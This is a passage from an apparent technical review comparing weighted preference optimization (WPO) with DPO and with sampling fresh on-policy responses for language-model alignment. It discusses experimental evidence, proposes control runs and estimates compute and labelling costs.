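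The speech experiments fit this explanation. In all four settings in the table, Vu and colleagues found that WPO changed the probabilities of both the expert speech and the system's original attempts less than DPO did. The difference was largest for GPT-SoVITS trained on recordings. The log-probability of its original attempts fell by 2.67 nats per token under DPO and 0.50 under WPO. WPO also reduced the error rate most in this setting. Where DPO had already improved a system, WPO's smaller changes brought little benefit and sometimes lost part of the improvement.

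The five-pass experiment counts against this explanation, but not decisively. If WPO only delayed overoptimization, DPO should have reached the same peak earlier. Zhou and colleagues found a lower peak for DPO, but they checked only at the end of each pass, so they would have missed a peak within the first pass, like those that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw.

Weighting only one response in each pair is a better test. When Zhou and colleagues used only the dispreferred response's weight, the results were generally similar to those of full WPO. When they used only the preferred response's weight, the results were worse than those of full WPO and, in most settings, worse than those of DPO. Both versions multiply the loss by a number that is usually below one, so smaller updates can't fully explain WPO's gains.

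Zhou and colleagues conclude that on-policy dispreferred responses matter more than on-policy preferred ones. But the weight of the dispreferred response also shrinks as that response becomes less likely, which slows further training on the pair. In the speech experiments, the log-probability of CosyVoice's original attempts fell by an average of 1.19 nats per token under WPO with recordings, which would cut an unaligned weight to 30% of its starting value. The one-sided results fit this slowing effect as well as they fit the on-policy explanation.

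### Unusual pairs

The weights might also help by filtering the dataset. Some of UltraFeedback's responses will be garbled, oddly formatted or in a style that a 7-billion-parameter model can't imitate. Such responses get low likelihoods from the start, so WPO reduces their influence. That could improve training even if the weights never changed afterwards, in which case the improvement wouldn't come from simulating on-policy data.

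WPO's gains are clearest on UltraFeedback and disappear on average in the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, where the starting model wrote every response. This pattern is consistent with filtering, since those experiments had few foreign responses to remove, but the on-policy explanation predicts it too.

Vu and colleagues' ablation is a limited test because they computed their extra weight under a frozen model and kept it fixed during training. With a weight proportional to the relative likelihood of the preferred speech, DPO had an error rate of 4.1%, the same as with a constant weight. But expert speech is usually clean, so there may have been little to filter.

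### Tuning

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use the same settings, because each may work best with different ones. For Llama 3, Zhou and colleagues searched over hyperparameters and settled on two passes with $\beta=0.01$ for both methods. DPO tends to overoptimize with a low $\beta$ and a second pass. Ackermann and colleagues got their best results with a $\beta$ ten times as high.

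IS-DPO has one more setting to tune than DPO, the cap on its weights. Nguyen and colleagues sweep over $\beta$ for summarization, which makes that comparison fairer than one at a single value, but they use one value of $\beta$ for every method on dialogue and UltraFeedback.

### The judge

In the WPO experiments, GPT-4 Turbo labelled the hybrid pairs, wrote some of the responses in them, and wrote AlpacaEval 2's baseline answers. A GPT-4 model also judged the results. DPO had the same data and judge, so this reliance on GPT-4 favours WPO over DPO only if the weights make a model better at learning which responses GPT-4 rates highly.

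In three of the four settings, WPO's gain is larger without length control than with it, which suggests that longer answers account for part of the raw gain. The length-controlled figures remove most of this effect, but they don't adjust for other stylistic differences.

Ackermann and colleagues also used one model, their gold reward model, as both labeller and judge, and WPO gained almost nothing on average, so this overlap isn't enough to produce a gain. Still, WPO's most reliable gains are on benchmarks that GPT-4 judges. On GSM8K and in speech recognition, where the score depends on matching a known answer or text, WPO lost to DPO more often than it won.

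### Controls that would separate the explanations

A few extra training runs could distinguish these explanations. Each control would use the same data and loss as WPO but remove one thing that the weights do:

| Control | What it keeps from WPO | What it would mean if it matched WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Give every pair in a batch that batch's average weight | The size of the updates over time | Smaller steps explain the gain |
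| Shuffle the weights among the pairs in each batch | The size of the updates and the spread of the weights | Which pairs get high weights doesn't matter |
| Compute the weights once from the starting model | The initial preference for likely pairs | Filtering explains the gain |
| Tune DPO's learning rate, $\beta$ and stopping point separately | Only the data | Tuning explains the gain |

For the first two controls, the weights should come from a WPO run at the same step, because a DPO run would produce different weights. If WPO beat all four controls, that would be good evidence that tracking the current policy's likelihoods helps. Evaluating with judges from outside the GPT-4 family, and on tests such as GSM8K, would show whether the advantage depends on the judge.

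The experiment would take little compute. Zhou and colleagues report that a Mistral run takes about 1.5 hours on eight H100 processors, so running the first three controls with five seeds each would take roughly a day on the same hardware, though tuning DPO would take longer.

Comparing likelihood weights with ratio weights requires a dataset with a known data policy. The dataset of Ackermann and colleagues would work well, because they generated its responses with their own models. Their published results don't include this comparison, since they used likelihood weights in DPO but ratio weights to retrain a separate reward model for PPO. On Pythia 1B, WPO reached 47.0% and their two-stage method 71.4%, but PPO without weights reached 62.9%. A fair test would try each kind of weight in the same DPO loss, adjusted to give the same effective sample size so that neither benefits from lower variance.

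## Weighting compared with sampling new responses

Unlike weighting, sampling from the policy adds comparisons that were never in the dataset. If a model starts to open every answer with an apology during training, newly sampled answers will contain the apology, and a judge can mark them down.

The new labels matter as much as the new responses. Unlabelled samples, like those in HyPO, can only pull the policy back towards the reference policy. A person, another language model or a reward model must judge whether a new response is good. The main attraction of weighting is that it requires neither generating new responses nor judging them.

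### How developers obtain new pairs

The simplest way to sample new responses is the standard version of DPO, in which the starting model generates a few responses per prompt and a judge ranks them.

Statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO) aims at a different distribution. DPO tries to estimate the optimal policy, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that the best data for this estimate would come from the optimal policy itself. Nobody can sample from that policy directly, so they approximate it. They train a ranking model on human comparisons and define the reward $r(x,y)$ of a response as the log-odds that it beats a fixed baseline response. They then generate candidates from the starting model and accept each with probability

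$$\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. At their default of $\beta=0.5$, a candidate whose reward is 1 below the maximum has a 14% chance of acceptance, and one that is 2 below has a 2% chance. A very large $\beta$ accepts everything, which gives plain samples from the starting model. A $\beta$ near zero accepts only the top candidates, which Liu and colleagues consider too trusting of the ranking model.

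Rejection sampling is closely related to ratio weighting. It accepts each response with a probability proportional to the ratio of the response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the starting model. Ratio weighting multiplies the loss by such a ratio, while RSO uses it to decide which new responses to keep. The accepted responses then all count equally, but the developer has spent compute generating the rejected ones.

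Liu and colleagues generated 64 candidates per prompt and kept 8. This can make a response at most eight times as frequent as it was among the candidates, so the selection shifts the distribution by at most $\log 8$, or about 2.1 nats. Exact ratio weights on 60,000 old pairs become unreliable when the shift is about that large.

Liu and colleagues report that a 770-million-parameter policy trained with RSO beat one trained with DPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, according to a reward model, language-model judges and human raters. But DPO learned from the original human labels, while RSO learned from the labels of an 11-billion-parameter ranking model that agreed with 70–73% of held-out human comparisons. The result therefore reflects a change of labeller as well as a change of responses. The study also includes training on pairs that the starting model wrote and the ranking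 model labelled, and comparing RSO with this method is the better test of rejection sampling itself.

In *iterative DPO*, developers repeatedly sample responses from the latest model, label them and train on them for a while. According to *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), Meta trained its Llama 3 models this way, using $\beta=0.1$ for several rounds and replacing the reference policy in each round.

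Replacing the reference policy also loosens the overall KL constraint, because each round penalizes only the distance from the latest model. In the PPO ablation on Pythia 1B, that change alone accounted for most of the improvement. Some of the gains from iterative DPO may therefore come from replacing the reference policy rather than from fresh data.

A new round of sampling also resets the ratio weights. The current policy has just generated the data, so every weight starts at one, and the developer knows the denominator of each weight. If the policy moves by less than about a nat before the next round, exact weights could correct the drift without losing most of the pairs.

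*Online DPO* samples two responses from the current policy at every step, uses a judge to pick the better one, and takes one gradient step on that preference. The judge is often a language model with written instructions or a preference model trained on older comparisons. The data stays on-policy, but responses must be generated and judged during training.

Sampling new responses throughout training doesn't always beat weighting. In the gold-reward-model experiments that included WPO as a baseline, PPO scored 62.9% to WPO's 47.0% on Pythia 1B, but 47.3% to WPO's 64.5% on Pythia 2.8B. The offline methods also did better than the online ones when labelled data was scarce, perhaps because a reward model trained on few comparisons mislabels too many new responses.

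### Data sources in the WPO experiments

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, changing the data raised win rates far more than weighting did. For Mistral, replacing UltraFeedback with hybrid data raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 17.3 points, while weighting the UltraFeedback pairs raised it by 3.8 points. For Llama 3, the gains were 16.0 and 5.6 points. The gain from weighting was 22% of the gain from hybrid data for Mistral and 35% for Llama 3.

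This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because the hybrid data also has new labels and some new answers from GPT-4 Turbo. These may give the trained model an advantage on AlpacaEval 2 regardless of where the other responses came from.

The two datasets also cover different prompts, because Zhou and colleagues dropped any prompt without a suitable hybrid pair. Adding UltraFeedback pairs for the missing prompts raised WPO's win rate from 42.0% to 43.1% for Mistral and from 45.8% to 48.6% for Llama 3, so old comparisons can still usefully supplement new ones.

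Zhou and colleagues also trained both models with WPO on purely on-policy data. Hybrid data gave the best results for both. On-policy data worked better than UltraFeedback for Llama 3 but slightly worse for Mistral. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to the quality of the starting models, since Mistral's own responses were poor examples to learn from. They concede that WPO does not fully close the gap between off-policy and on-policy training, and that on-policy data remains important.

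Their results improved when they weighted pairs by the dispreferred response alone, but not by the preferred response alone. This suggests that a developer could take dispreferred responses from the current policy and preferred ones from a stronger model. But this can fail. Vu and colleagues used such pairs in their speech experiments, and DPO and WPO raised both systems' error rates when the preferred speech was a human recording. Weighting by one response also differs from sampling it, because the weight scales the whole pair's gradient and doesn't change either text.

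### Online and offline training from the same labels

In an influential early comparison, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies online and offline using the same preference data. Most of their experiments used policies with 770 million parameters, which is small by present standards. They relabelled four public datasets with a gold preference model of 11 billion parameters. For offline training, they applied the IPO loss directly to these pairs. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then applied the same loss to new pairs that the current policy generated and the smaller model labelled.

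The online policy therefore received no extra information about the gold model's preferences. It still generally had a higher win rate than the offline policy at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. Poor tuning of the offline runs is an unlikely explanation, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

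They then tested whether online training does better because it covers more responses. They saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, where it came close to the online result. Both runs used the same responses and labels, so coverage alone can't explain the gap. The runs differ in whether the policy trains on each pair at a time when it would plausibly write those responses.

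Weighting is supposed to correct this mismatch. Tang and colleagues did not test it on the shuffled dataset, which would be a good place to do so because it contains responses from policies at every stage of training. The data policy is a mixture of the online run's successive versions, so a developer with a few dozen saved checkpoints could estimate its probabilities and compute ratio weights.

Partial shuffling made no difference in small amounts, but performance dropped significantly beyond a certain point. Sampling therefore doesn't need to happen at every step, which is encouraging for methods that sample in rounds.

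Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated a dataset with the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and labeled it with the gold model. Offline training on this data improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an early online policy worked better than pairs from an early and a late online policy. The starting model's response would usually be the worse of the two, so this result agrees with the evidence from WPO's one-sided weights.

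The original offline data was also hard to improve on. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on all the responses in it, so the data was already close to on-policy. Ratio weights would have been near one at the first step, so the gap between online and offline training must have come mostly from changes in the policy during training. Giving more weight to responses that were already likely under the starting model, as WPO does, would have corrected little.

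The order of the training data mattered more in some experiments than in others. When Tang and colleagues replaced the IPO loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled data also came closer to online training in two of three tasks, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. If that trend continues, large models depend less on the order of the data and more on which responses it contains. Weighting would then help less, because it can imitate a better order but can't add responses.

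### When a model's own responses help

More recent studies find that fresh responses are better for some models and worse for others. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, removed one weakness of the WPO comparison by using the same judge for every pair. They used PairRM, a small preference model, both to relabel UltraFeedback and to label pairs sampled from the model in training. Each model then went through up to two rounds of DPO, and each round used either the UltraFeedback pairs or fresh ones. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Zephyr here is a fine-tuned Mistral 7B from the same project as the Mistral model in the WPO experiments.

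| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Old | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Old, then old | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Old, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Fresh, then old | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% |

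Fresh pairs were better for Llama 3 in both rounds, while old pairs were better for the two smallest models. Zephyr did best with old pairs in the first round and fresh pairs in the second, with a win rate 14 points higher than after two rounds of fresh pairs. Starting from a fixed dataset can therefore be better even when a developer can sample new responses.

Sun and colleagues explain this pattern with two stages of training. A weak model first needs varied examples from other sources, because it rarely writes a good response itself. Once it can write good responses, it gains more from high-quality examples. To test this, they trained Zephyr on response pairs written by Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In a second round, after a first on UltraFeedback,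 the Llama 3 pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses.

The second-round result also helps separate the effect of response quality from the effect of on-policy sampling. Llama 3's responses were off-policy for Zephyr, but they produced about two thirds as much gain as fresh samples. Much of the apparent benefit of on-policy data in that round may therefore come from replacing UltraFeedback with better text. The remaining four points could come from on-policy sampling or from some other difference between the two sets of responses.

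Sun and colleagues also propose a simple test for choosing between new and existing data. For each prompt, a judge compares two of the model's own responses with two from the dataset. If the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should train on newly sampled pairs, and otherwise on the dataset's pairs. The paper's formula for the score swaps the two counts, but its algorithm and reported values fit this description.

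For Llama 3, the model's own responses won 62% of comparisons before training. For Zephyr, they won 40% before training and 66% after a round on UltraFeedback, and the type of data that helped more changed accordingly. The test failed for Zephyr after a round on fresh pairs, when its own responses won 58% of comparisons but old pairs helped more. The test also gave the right answer for the small models, but this evidence is weaker because they appear to have been trained only once in each setting. At a win rate of 5%, sampling error on 805 prompts is about 0.8 points, and several of the differences are not much larger.

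These results make it harder to attribute WPO's gain on Mistral to simulating on-policy data. Real on-policy data was slightly worse than UltraFeedback for Mistral in the WPO experiments, and seven points worse for Zephyr in the first round here. Yet weights meant to make UltraFeedback resemble on-policy data raised Mistral's win rate by 3.8 points. Weighting may help because it favours responses Mistral is already likely to produce while keeping text from stronger models, which avoids training on Mistral's own poor answers. But smaller updates or the filtering of unusual pairs would explain the gain just as well.

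Matrenok and colleagues also found that whether the dataset's responses or new samples work better depends on how good the dataset's responses are. They tested DPO and three other methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral 7B, and scored all the data with one reward model, ArmoRM. Each method started from either the original model or one first fine-tuned on the preferred responses. It then trained on the dataset's responses, the best and worst of six new samples, or a random pair of new samples, for six settings per dataset. Matrenok and colleagues call the new samples off-policy because the model generates them before preference training, but the samples are on-policy at the first training step.

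Most methods did best when trained on the existing responses in Magpie-Air, which came from a stronger model than either of the two models being trained. On UltraFeedback, most did best when trained on new samples. UltraFeedback's responses were much worse than what the two models already wrote. Fine-tuning on its preferred responses alone cut the Llama model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.1% to 9.8%, and Mistral's from 27.2% to 13.4%.

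The better source also depended on $\beta$. Matrenok and colleagues trained the Llama model on Magpie-Air with their own method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which learns from the scores of single responses instead of pairs. At $\beta=0.1$, new samples gave higher rewards than the dataset's responses. At $\beta=0.003$, the dataset's responses gave the highest rewards overall. A likely reason is that a strong KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where its own samples are the most informative, while a weak penalty lets it move towards the dataset's responses, which came from a stronger model. Matrenok and colleagues warn that using a weak penalty with the dataset's responses suits narrow tasks but would be unstable in large training pipelines.

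Training on newly sampled responses can also make a model worse. When Sun and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with SLiC's hinge loss, a round on UltraFeedback raised Llama 3's win rate to 28.9%, but a second round on newly sampled pairs lowered it to 12.7%. The same sequence had worked well with DPO. Each round therefore still needs to be checked before the next one starts, even when the data is on-policy.

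### Equal compute and equal labels

None of these studies compares weighting with sampling at equal compute and with equal labels. Tang and colleagues kept the gold labels fixed but not the compute, and they did not test weighting. Sun and colleagues used the same judge for old and fresh pairs, but they did not match the compute or test weighting. Zhou and colleagues used weighting with every data source, but the labels and the models that wrote the responses changed with the source.

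Training on newly sampled pairs would take roughly 2.25 times as much arithmetic as training on existing ones, if five responses are generated for each prompt and scored by a judge the same size as the policy. A forward pass through a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about four. For a pair of equally long responses, DPO runs both passes through the policy and a forward pass through the reference policy, which comes to 16 operations per parameter for each token position. Generating the five responses adds 10, and scoring them adds another 10. Generating RSO's 64 candidates would add 128 before any scoring.

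The difference in running time is usually larger, because a model generates text one token at a time, which uses the processors less efficiently. In the gold-reward-model experiments, PPO training of Pythia 1B took 507 minutes on eight A100 processors, most of it spent generating responses. Computing ratio weights for the whole dataset took about 10 minutes, and WPO's weights add even less time.

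By the arithmetic above, an equal-compute comparison would give WPO a little over two passes through the old data for each pass of DPO on fresh pairs. The extra pass may help WPO little, since longer training did not improve its results and sometimes made them worse. A developer could instead use the saved compute for tuning or a larger model, so a fair test should allow that too.

Labelling new responses can be a larger expense than the compute needed to sample and train on them. If a person takes one minute per comparison, labelling 60,000 new pairs takes 1,000 hours, and another round takes 1,000 more. Weighting then requires far less human work than sampling because it reuses the existing labels. A language model or reward model can label new pairs with little human work, but the quality of those labels depends on how accurately the model judges the policy's latest responses.

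Those verdicts become less accurate as training proceeds. Tang and colleagues found that their learned preference model agreed with the gold model less often as the online policy moved away from the original data, though it generally remained much more accurate than the trained policies' implicit rewards. Sampling with a learned judge can therefore also lead to overoptimization, and avoiding this eventually requires new labels from people or a better judge.
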